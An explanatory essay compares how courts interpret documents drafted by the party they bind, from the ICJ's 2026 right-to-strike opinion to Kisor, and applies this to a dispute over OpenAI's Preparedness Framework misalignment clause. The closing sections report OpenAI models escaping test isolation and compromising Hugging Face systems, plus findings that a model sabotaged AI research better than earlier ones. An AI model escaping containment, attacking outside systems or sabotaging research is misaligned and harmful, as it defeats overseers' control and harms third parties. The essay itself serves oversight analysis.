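### A convention that does not mention strikes

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. In 1948 it adopted Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, which now has 158 parties. The Convention does not mention strikes, but the ILO's committee of legal experts came to read it as protecting them, and said so plainly in 1992. Employers' representatives had contested that interpretation since 1989, and in 2012 the dispute stopped the ILO's main conference committee from examining any cases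 of non-compliance. In 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the ICJ to settle the dispute.

The employers relied heavily on the preparatory work. *The Right to Strike*, an analysis from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland also argued that this work showed the silence to be deliberate. In its written statement, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that the negotiators had agreed on various provisions as a package, and that the court should not upset the balance between them. This resembles McNollgast's view of a statute as a bargain.

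In the ICJ's advisory proceedings on the *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, some participants wanted the court to give the negotiating record more weight than usual. The Vienna Convention leaves room for an international organization's own rules, and they argued that the ILO had a practice of treating preparatory work as especially important because it preserves what governments, employers and workers said to one another. In its opinion of 21 May 2026, the court was "not persuaded" that this practice amounted to such a rule, and it gave the record no importance "beyond that envisaged under Article 32."

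The court then turned to Article 31 and reasoned that silence on a subject does not exclude it unless the text, context and purpose point that way. Article 3 of the labour convention gives workers' organizations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes." Article 10 defines these organizations as bodies for "furthering and defending" their members' interests. The court concluded that the broad word "activities" could cover strikes. The convention requires unions to respect national law and lets states restrict the rights of soldiers and police, but these limits did not exclude strikes. The convention's purpose did not exclude them either, since unions use strikes to improve working conditions.

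Striking is obviously a union activity, but the word "activities" leaves it less certain whether a right to organize activities protects each of them from being banned. To decide that, the court relied mostly on the Convention's purpose and on other treaties. It pointed to two human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. Only four of the Convention's parties belong to neither covenant, and the court inferred that the parties shared an understanding that freedom of association includes striking. CEBRI reports that the four dissenting judges objected that the covenant protecting the right to strike lists it separately from freedom of association, which suggests that the two are different.

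States' conduct since 1948 did not settle the question under Article 31. A "significant majority" had accepted the experts' interpretation, but some had openly opposed it, so the court could not find the agreement that the article requires. Applying Article 31 as a whole, it still held that the right was protected.

### The questionnaire on public officials

In paragraph 101 of its opinion, the ICJ found nothing ambiguous, obscure or absurd in its reading of the text, but decided that it could still consult the preparatory record to see "whether or not" the record confirmed that reading. Before the ruling, OnLabor's *From the Shop Floor to World Court*, a commentary sympathetic to the unions, had argued that the court could look at preparatory materials only if the text was ambiguous or led to an absurd result, which leaves out their use to confirm a reading.

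The record begins in 1947, when the American Federation of Labor proposed a list of questions for the ILO to study. One was how far the law recognized and protected the right to strike. The ILO's permanent staff, the International Labour Office, commented that the question of strikes related "directly to the problem of freedom of association." But the UN resolution that put the subject on the ILO's agenda did not mention strikes.

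Some countries denied public officials the right to form unions, and the Office believed these countries' real aim was to stop officials from striking. It therefore sent governments a questionnaire and asked, among other things, whether the new rules should state that recognizing officials' right of association would "in no way prejudge" whether they could strike. In its summary of the first replies, the Office listed fourteen governments that said yes. The United Kingdom did not object, Mexico said no, and China left the question unanswered. The Netherlands and Sweden thought the Convention should not deal with the right to strike.

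The Office concluded that no provision on the right to strike was needed. Several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear," that the proposed Convention related only to freedom of association "and not to the right to strike," which the conference would take up under a separate item on conciliation and arbitration. According to the ILO's dossier for the ICJ (2023), nobody at the 1947 and 1948 conferences submitted an amendment expressly establishing or denying a right to strike.

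The court read the original replies, including a second round that the Office's summary had left out. It found that nearly all of them were about public officials, including Sweden's, which the Office had summarized more broadly. Only a few governments had written about strikes in general. The Netherlands wanted the Convention to leave the subject alone, and Norway wanted to keep it strictly separate from freedom of association. In paragraph 111, the court held that the drafters' intention on a general right to strike was "unclear," that they had left the question open, and that the record was therefore "inconclusive."

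Both sides could find support in these papers. OnLabor argued that nobody would have reserved the question of officials' strikes unless they assumed that the Convention protected other workers' strikes. That is possible, but a government might also have wanted the reservation to avoid an argument about its own civil servants. The Office's remark that the Convention did not concern the right to strike is more direct evidence, and it supports the employers. The Office was not a negotiating party, and it had read more into the replies than most of them contained. But its report was available to governments before they adopted the text, and American judges trust committee reports for the same reason.

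### What an inconclusive record does

The court held by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike, without deciding the right's scope or the conditions for using it. Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Mahmoud Hmoud voted against. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), the legal scholar Julia Emtseva describes how much the judges disagreed about the preparatory work. Tomka thought strikes had come up only once in the negotiations, as a side issue, which "leaves little doubt" that the negotiators never intended to include such a right. He accused the majority of "cherry-picking" the parts of the record "that suit its conclusion." Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, who voted with the majority, thought the text was so clear that the court did not need to look at the record.

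Tomka and the majority seem to have looked for different things in the negotiating record. The majority had already read the word "activities" to include strikes, so it looked for evidence that the drafters had excluded them, and the record shows no clear decision to do so. Tomka started from the Convention's silence and looked for evidence that the drafters had included strikes, and there is hardly any. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the evidence for exclusion but a generous one of the evidence for inclusion. Which approach is right depends on how much the text had already settled, which the record was supposed to help test.

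Emtseva gives the majority some credit for examining the employers' best evidence in public when it could have dismissed it. But she worries that the opinion gives courts a template for reaching a result under Article 31, then opening the negotiating record and discounting whatever they find there as inconclusive. Mortenson quotes a similar complaint from 1988 by Kenneth Vandevelde, who suspected that courts read the negotiating history whether or not the text seems clear, cite it as confirmation when it agrees with their first impression, and can disregard it when it does not.

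The opinion gives some grounds for the worry. The ICJ set out to learn whether the record confirmed its reading, but never explained what it would have done if the record had contradicted it. On Mortenson's account, it would have had to reconsider whether "activities" was as clear as it had seemed. The court instead moved on to other supplementary means and found that they all confirmed its reading. One was the practice of the "significant majority" of states, which had failed the test in Article 31 because other states disagreed. Another was the view of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which the court gave "great weight" although the employers had contested it for decades.

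Yet a court that honestly applied Article 32 would often find the record inconclusive, because negotiators seldom discuss the question that later comes to court. The negotiators in 1948 were mostly thinking about civil servants. We cannot tell from one opinion whether the judges would have been as cautious about an equally thin record that supported their reading. They were less cautious elsewhere in the opinion. Saint Lucia belongs to neither of the 1966 covenants, but because there was no sign that it had ever objected, the court counted it among the states that understand the Convention to protect strikes.

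## How courts read a text written by the party it binds

Statutes and treaties usually have several authors, and the judges who interpret them had no part in the drafting. An organisation that writes rules for itself can be both their only author and their interpreter. Suppose a private library prints this promise on its membership cards: "Members may keep any book for thirty days without charge." A member returns a novel on the thirtieth day, borrows it again, and receives a bill two weeks later. The library says it meant thirty days in total.

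That explanation is harder to trust than a committee report. The library chose the words and could have added "in total." It holds the only record of what its managers discussed, so it can produce the minutes that help its case and withhold the rest. It also offered the explanation after the argument began, and it saves money if the member accepts it. Yet nobody is better placed to know what the promise was for. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2026, when it explained what it had meant by a clause of its own safety framework. Courts have dealt with the same difficulty in contracts, investment documents, advertisements and government regulations, and have not settled on one rule.

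### Intentions that one side keeps to itself

In contract law, an intention that a party never expressed generally doesn't count. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known statement of this rule, the objective theory of contract, in a 1911 New York case that MDWiki's *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank of New York* describes as a landmark. He wrote that a contract has "nothing to do with the personal, or individual, intent of the parties" and is instead an obligation that the law attaches to what people do, especially their words. If "twenty bishops" proved that a party had meant something unusual by his words, the law would still hold him to their usual meaning, unless there had been a mutual mistake or something similar.

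The remark is much better known than the case, in which a trustee in bankruptcy tried to recover securities from a bank. The trustee won in both lower courts. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court of the United States as *National City Bank of New York v. Hotchkiss* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that the bank had allegedly received the securities as a "preference," a transfer that favours one creditor over the others.

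Hand's rule protects people who rely on what they can read. Someone who joins the library because of the card cannot know what the managers privately meant by it. If private intentions counted, anyone who regretted a bargain could claim to have meant something else, and the other side could seldom disprove it. But evidence of intention can still be relevant under the rule if both sides shared that intention. If the librarian had told the member before she joined that the limit was thirty days in total, and she had agreed, both would have understood the limit the same way. Legal systems disagree about how a court may use such evidence.

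### What the parties said before they signed

English courts refuse to use negotiations to interpret a contract, even though both sides took part in them. In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd* (2009), the House of Lords applied this rule to a dispute over more than £3.5 million. Chartbrook owned land in Wandsworth, south-west London, where the housebuilder Persimmon was to build and sell flats. Persimmon promised a minimum payment for the land, which came to £53,438 for a 700-square-foot flat. It also promised an "Additional Residential Payment" of "23.4% of the price achieved for each Residential Unit in excess of" that minimum, less the cost of any incentives for buyers.

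Chartbrook subtracted the minimum from the sale price and claimed 23.4% of the remainder. Persimmon calculated 23.4% of the whole sale price and offered the excess over the minimum. For a flat sold at £250,000 without incentives, Chartbrook's method gave £45,996 and Persimmon's gave £5,062. For the whole development, the figures were £4,484,862 and £897,051.

The grammar favoured Chartbrook, which won in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. Lord Hoffmann, with whom the other Lords agreed, thought Chartbrook's reading made no commercial sense. Both companies had expected a flat of that size to sell for about £200,000. On Chartbrook's reading, the "additional" payment would be due on every flat that sold for more than £53,438, so only a collapse in the market could prevent it. Hoffmann concluded that something had gone wrong with the wording and that a reasonable person who knew the background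 would understand it as Persimmon did.

Persimmon had also asked the court to consider its letters. In May 2001 it had offered Chartbrook a share of the revenue "if the project performs better than is currently anticipated," which fits Persimmon's reading well. Hoffmann accepted that a court might occasionally find "the gold of a genuine consensus" in such papers, but he excluded them as a guide to the contract's meaning. He wrote that statements made in negotiations were "drenched in subjectivity" and that, if courts admitted them, lawyers would have to search them in every dispute. He also feared that negotiators would start writing letters for judges to read, as ministers had begun to do with their speeches after *Pepper v Hart*.

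A party that loses because of this rule has two other remedies. It can ask a court for rectification, which corrects a document that fails to record what the parties agreed. It can also argue that both sides negotiated on a shared assumption about a word's meaning, which neither may now deny. The letters were admissible for rectification, and the evidence on that claim was a good test of Hand's rule. The two men who ran Chartbrook testified that they had always understood the formula their way. The trial judge believed them, although one had calculated on his own copy of the May letter the sale price at which the extra payment would begin on Persimmon's reading. Hoffmann thought their honest belief did not matter. If the contract had meant what Chartbrook claimed, he would have corrected it to match what a reasonable reader would have taken the letter to mean.

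Persimmon's solicitors had drafted the formula, and the court accepted Persimmon's reading of it. It did so because a reader could work out that meaning from the contract and its commercial background, without relying on Persimmon's own account of what it meant.

Hoffmann also discussed documents that strangers will read. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had interpreted the articles of association (the internal rules) of a company that managed a block of flats. The court ignored background facts that all the original signatories would have known, because anyone might consult the articles in the public register and most such readers would not know them. This limit on background facts seems more relevant to a published policy than the rule about negotiations.

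The rule against using negotiations to interpret a contract still stands. Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of contract* describes *Westfield Park v Harworth Estates* (2025), in which a further payment for some land depended on a reduction in a "zone of influence." The Coal Authority had agreed to allow static caravans on more of the land, and the trial judge thought that was enough to trigger the payment. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the zone itself had not shrunk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal overturns High Court's interpretation of deferred consideration clause*, the court criticised the judge for focusing on the negotiations. RPC's *No exceptions to exclusionary rule* reports another appeal in which the court would consider earlier documents to learn a contract's commercial purpose, but not what the parties meant by its words. That distinction is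 hard to maintain, since the court in *Chartbrook* relied largely on purpose to decide what the words meant.

The UN convention on the international sale of goods has the opposite rule about negotiations. Under Article 8 (CISG-online, *Art. 8 CISG*), a court should consider all relevant circumstances, including the negotiations, the parties' established practices and what they did afterwards. United Nations treaty records (1980) list 97 parties to the convention.

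Hoffmann attributed the difference to French legal thought, in which a court tries to discover what the parties actually intended. Article 8 is less subjective than his explanation suggests, because one party's intent governs only if the other "knew or could not have been unaware" of it. Otherwise the court asks how a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood the statement. A tribunal applying the convention would therefore ignore a manager's unspoken thoughts, as Hand would, but the systems differ over what to do with the letters the manager sent.

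### Documents that readers can only accept or refuse

Chartbrook and Persimmon could both propose changes to their contract, but in *SI Management L.P. v. Wininger* (1998), the Supreme Court of Delaware considered a limited partnership agreement that about 1,850 investors had signed but had not helped to write. The general partner, which ran the partnership, wanted to dissolve it and had to amend the agreement first. Under one paragraph, certain rights of the investors took effect only after the partnership had received an opinion from an independent lawyer chosen by the investors. The general partner argued that this applied only to amendments that investors proposed. Two investors sued, arguing that it applied to the general partner's amendments too.

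The court found the wording "ambiguous, at best." It refused to consider a passage the general partner offered in support of its reading, from the memorandum investors had received before they signed. The court reasoned that outside evidence helps only when it can show what all the parties intended, and these investors had faced a "take it or leave it" proposal. It applied *contra proferentem*, the rule that ambiguous wording counts against the party responsible for it. American courts had long read insurance policies this way, because the insurer controls the wording and ought to make it clear to "a reasonable policyholder."

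The general partner's new owners objected that they, like the investors, had not written the agreement and had accepted its terms as they stood when they bought the business. The court replied that the general partner was still the same entity and that a change of owner did not excuse it. The rule therefore depends on which party controlled the wording, regardless of what the people now in charge know about it.

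The court's reasoning is persuasive for a drafter's private notes but less so for the memorandum, which investors could have read before deciding whether to join. The memorandum may therefore be good evidence of how a reasonable investor understood the agreement. Ignoring it may have made little difference, since the court found some merit in the argument that the memorandum was itself ambiguous or did not help the general partner.

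The decision was also preliminary. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the plan from taking effect, and told the lower court to find out whether the investors who sued had negotiated these terms. A year earlier, the court had held that judges should consider outside evidence when two businesses have bargained as equals over an ambiguous clause. However, its approach to documents written by one side remained in use. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Interprets Confusing Indemnification Provision* describes a 2009 case in which a Delaware judge again read an ambiguous partnership agreement against the partnership.

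Courts use *contra proferentem* to decide who should bear the consequences of unclear wording, not to discover what anyone meant, and they can use it to give a clause a meaning that its author never had in mind. The rule applies only when the text has more than one fair reading, so a reader cannot use it to turn a clear but disappointing promise into a better one.

### Claims made to the public

People who read an advertisement usually sign nothing and may not be able to prove a contract. US consumer-protection law covers them in a different way, based on how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, set out its version of the test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their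 decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Under the same policy statement, the agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it. Evidence of what the company meant can therefore be used against it, but an innocent intention is not a defence.

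In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a federal appeals court applied California's reasonable-consumer test to a snack for toddlers. The packet showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the snack contained no juice from any of them. Gerber pointed to the accurate ingredient list on the side, but the court allowed the lawsuit to continue because reasonable consumers should not have to check the small print to correct a misleading impression from the front. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court held that shoppers could be expected to look at the back of a shampoo bottle when the words on the front were ambiguous rather than misleading. A company can therefore explain an unclear claim if it puts the explanation where consumers will find it when they read the claim.

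This test determines whether a statement misled people, which is a narrower question than what a promise requires. If a company breaks an ambitious promise that no customer relied on, a court applying consumer law might have nothing to decide.

### Agencies that interpret their own rules

American courts have most trusted an author's reading of its own text when the author is a government agency. Agencies write detailed regulations under powers from Congress, and these regulations bind the agency as well as the public. From 1945, the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation unless the reading was plainly wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court kept this practice by five votes to four but restricted it.

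James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied in 1982 for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist found that he did not have the disorder. Kisor reopened his claim in 2006 and won, but the department paid him only from that year. He could get earlier payments if the department had overlooked "relevant" service records, and he had found two that confirmed he had fought in a particular battle. The department replied that the records were not relevant to its refusal because nobody had disputed that he fought there. An appeals court thought both readings of "relevant" were reasonable and accepted the department's.

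Justice Elena Kagan made the best case for heeding the author, in a part of her opinion that three colleagues joined. She argued that anyone puzzled by a memo or an email would ask the person who wrote it. An agency's drafters often know which cases they meant to include. They also know what the rule is for, which helps with borderline cases. For example, deciding whether the limit on liquids and gels in hand luggage covers a jar of truffle pâté requires knowing why liquids are dangerous on an aircraft, and airport security officials know that better than judges do.

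Kagan admitted that the argument has limits. If the drafters never thought about a problem, they cannot report what they meant, although they can still explain the rule's purpose. The argument also weakens as time passes, and more so if the agency has changed its mind. Her wider argument relied on a presumption that when Congress lets an agency write rules, it also wants the agency to resolve their ambiguities. That presumption is about Congress, so a private library cannot rely on it when interpreting its own membership card.

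The majority's conditions on deference largely guard against the author's self-interest. A judge must first try to resolve the uncertainty with every ordinary tool of interpretation, and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. Otherwise an agency could write a new rule while pretending to explain the old one. The agency's reading must also fall within the range of meanings the judge has found reasonable.

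The reading must be the agency's official position, which rules out a mid-level official's speech or a memo about a telephone call. It must draw on the agency's expertise, so an agency gets no deference on a question such as lawyers' fees. It must also reflect "fair and considered judgment." Judges should not defer to a "convenient litigating position" or a rationalisation of something the agency has already done. This usually excludes interpretations that first appear in a legal brief. The Court accepted one in 1997, but the agency was not a party to that case and gave its view because the Court asked for it.

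Finally, judges should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects. They will rarely defer to an agency that contradicts its earlier interpretation or tries to penalise long-standing conduct it had never addressed. The concern is similar to the one behind Lord Steyn's estoppel reading of *Pepper v Hart*, which would hold a government to the assurances it gave Parliament.

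Critics of deference, including Scalia, had argued that it rewards agencies for writing vague rules and filling in the meaning later. Kagan replied that there was "scarcely an anecdote" to support this, and that agencies have reasons to be clear, since people obey clear rules more readily and a later administration can reinterpret a vague one. The lack of examples is some evidence against the critics' claim, though an official who left a rule vague on purpose would probably not say so. Gorsuch objected in his separate opinion in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that deference makes judges accept a reading even when it is not "the best and fairest" one.

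Hammond and Walker (2025), in *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*, examined 466 decisions from the five years after *Kisor* in which lower courts reviewed an agency's reading of a regulation. Most of the decisions mentioned ambiguity, and in about two-thirds of those the court found the regulation unambiguous. Agencies won 52% of the cases in which the court found no ambiguity and 84% of those in which it found some. When judges deferred, they worked through all the conditions the Supreme Court had set only 42% of the time. Hammond and Walker did not study earlier cases in the same way, so their figures do not measure how much *Kisor* changed.

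The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes in 2024, but that decision did not overrule *Kisor*, which concerns regulations. In Kisor's own case, the Supreme Court set new limits on deference and sent the case back to the appeals court, which decided that "relevant" was not genuinely ambiguous and ruled against him again, without deferring to the department.

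## The 2026 dispute over a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described one clause of its Preparedness Framework as ambiguous and explained what the company had meant by it. The clause concerns safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' wishes while the company's own staff are using it. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the clause, and at least one lawyer who read the documents saw no ambiguity.

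### The wording of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

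OpenAI set out the consequences in a table. Each row describes a threshold, with separate columns for the risk that a model at that level creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Three of the four entries in that row's safeguards column cover the model's security, misuse by outsiders and help for cyberdefence. The other entry, which is in dispute, requires safeguards against misalignment, at a standard illustrated in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment." A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not want, and internal deployment is use within the company.

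That entry does not depend on how independently the model can act. But in the neighbouring column, on risk, OpenAI wrote that a model that can get past its sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" a capability called long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk.

Long-range autonomy appears again in a second table, which lists capabilities that OpenAI was still researching. The term there means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI wrote under the heading "Potential response" that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model with this capability was also High or Critical in any of the three main areas.

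These passages allow two readings. On the broad reading, any model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. On the narrow reading, such a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy.

### The note in the system card

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but concluded that it could no longer rule this out after the model passed all three of the company's cyber tests. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for the previous Codex model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling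 GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity."

OpenAI relied on an argument about autonomy, although it could have tried arguing that a model it was treating as High only as a precaution did not trigger the whole row. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said its "intended meaning" was that they are needed only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. It cited no draft or earlier statement to support this account of what it had meant.

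Just before the note, OpenAI said it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, with a system that checked activity only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, in which it would have to assess whether its protections were good enough. It also acknowledged that it had no threshold or robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The broad reading would therefore have required more than OpenAI's monitoring could provide, while the narrow reading made the requirement depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well.

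The card's evidence about autonomy is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated networks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security lab. The framework's definition also describes completing a serious attack alone, which takes more than the ability to work for a long time. OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But it resolved two similar doubts in opposite ways, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

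### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. If so, OpenAI may also have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

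Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the relevant documents and that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought OpenAI was calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The experts included the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review each model under the framework. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

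OpenAI's reply is harder to defend than it appears, because a company that calls its own wording ambiguous concedes that a reader could fairly take it the other way. The company can still say it meant something different, but it can't easily say the critics misread the text.

### Reading the document on its own terms

The column of requirements supports the broad reading. In the cyber row, OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could easily have added "if the model has long-range autonomy." The corresponding rows for biology and self-improvement have no misalignment entry, which suggests that OpenAI singled out cyber capability on purpose.

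OpenAI's best argument is about purpose. Under the framework, it chooses safeguards by working out how "the associated risk of severe harm" could arise and finding protections that address each possibility. In the framework's change log, it described safeguards "tailored to the specific risks they are intended to address." The only risk in the High cyber row that clearly involves a misaligned model arises with long-range autonomy. Without that autonomy, the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. Justice Brewer reasoned similarly about the rector's contract in *Holy Trinity*.

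The second table also supports the broad reading, though less strongly. It already calls for a misalignment report on any autonomous model that is High in any area, so a cyber entry limited to autonomous models would add very little. On the broad reading, both tables have a use, because the cyber entry covers all High cyber models and the second table extends a similar protection to autonomous models that are High in biology or self-improvement. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only a "potential response," which the cyber entry turns into a firm rule. That is a fair point, but OpenAI would then have made a firm rule depend on a capability it had left in the research table because its understanding of the threat was not yet mature.

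Appendix C.2, which the disputed entry cites, is even harder to reconcile with the narrow reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. Four of them are that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people or other systems would catch it misbehaving, and that it lacks the access to do harm. The fifth is "Lack of Autonomous Capability," which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim for a model subject to it. The claim makes sense on the broad reading, under which High cyber capability triggers the requirement and demonstrating a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

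The appendix shows that the two readings are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. They differ mainly when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. The appendix doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI presented its contents as illustrations and the same list might be useful for risks outside the cyber row.

| A model with High cyber capability | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
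| has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| demonstrably lacks it | Required, but the lack of autonomy can satisfy the standard | Not required |
| may or may not have it | Required, so OpenAI must establish at least one of the claims | Unclear, because the framework does not settle who bears the doubt |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row. On the broad reading, OpenAI could still have complied by arguing that the model lacked autonomy, and the spokesperson's statement sounds like the start of that argument. But the argument would have rested on proxies. Apollo Research, an outside group whose results OpenAI included in the card, had found that the model was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, and warned that this might reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability."

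OpenAI's public statements from 2025 add little. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement OpenAI published with the framework, says that the two thresholds "map to specific operational commitments" and does not mention an autonomy condition for the cyber safeguards. The omission is weak evidence about the condition, because a short announcement can't cover every entry in a table. The quoted phrase is better evidence that OpenAI wanted readers to take the entries seriously as commitments.

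In April 2025, long before the dispute, at least one outside critic reviewed the new framework and concluded that High cyber capability probably triggered the misalignment safeguards, but that long-range autonomy might be needed as well. Nobody had yet accused OpenAI of a breach, so the critic had no allegation to support. The review counts against Calvin's view that the wording is clear. It also counts against OpenAI, because the critic found the broad reading more likely and noticed the problem about ten months before OpenAI, in its own words, "recently realized" that it existed.

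The broad reading is better on the document alone, mainly because of the unconditional entry and the appendix it cites, but the narrow reading is still possible. OpenAI's explanation therefore mattered. It first appeared alongside the decision it justified, a weakness the Supreme Court guarded against in *Kisor*.

### "All severity levels"

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Critics then asked whether the models had reached the framework's Critical threshold.

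The framework classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems that are in actual use and produce working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

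Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold. "I think a plain reading of it would say yes," he told Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. The unreleased model in the incident also appeared to Calvin to meet the criteria, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

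Johnston himself pointed out a weakness in the plain reading. It was unclear whether the exploits in the incident met the "all severity levels" requirement, or whether a model would also have to show something more serious, such as taking control of an operating system's core.

The phrase could mean exploits at every level of severity, including the highest, or exploits of any severity at all. The stricter sense seems more natural, as a shop that sells shoes "of all sizes" should have the largest. The risk column also supports it, since OpenAI wrote there about the danger of exploits "for all software." In July, the risk column thus favoured the reading that required less of OpenAI, as it had in February, when it suggested a condition that the requirement lacked.

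The critics had another argument, because the severity requirement applies only to the condition on exploits. A model that can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target also qualifies, whether or not it can produce exploits at every level. But it is unclear from the public accounts whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target. It is also debatable whether a model trying to do well on a cybersecurity test had been given the kind of "high level desired goal" that OpenAI had in mind. The incident was strong evidence of dangerous capability, but the wording of the two definitions was not enough to settle the rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made the more modest demand that, if this was not Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked.

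Johnston also returned to the clause. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the July incident had reportedly operated independently for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. This argument works even on OpenAI's reading of the clause, provided that days of independent work meet the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. It remained unclear whether the safeguards were in place, and whether a test of a model counts as "large-scale internal deployment," a phrase the framework does not define. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

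### How OpenAI came to rate a model Critical

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), writing that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. Sol was one of the two models Nolan had named in connection with the July incident. OpenAI did not explain why the incident left that rating unchanged and did not discuss the other, unreleased model by name.

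The announcement was mainly about a different model, Astra, which OpenAI said had not been involved. After a few days of internal tests, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent for signs of misalignment.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. It confirmed that a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, but did not specify which one Astra had met. Its summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the condition about exploits, except that it leaves out "all severity levels." The evidence it gave would largely satisfy even the stricter sense of that phrase. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's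 protections and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI could therefore reach its rating without explaining how severe an exploit has to be.

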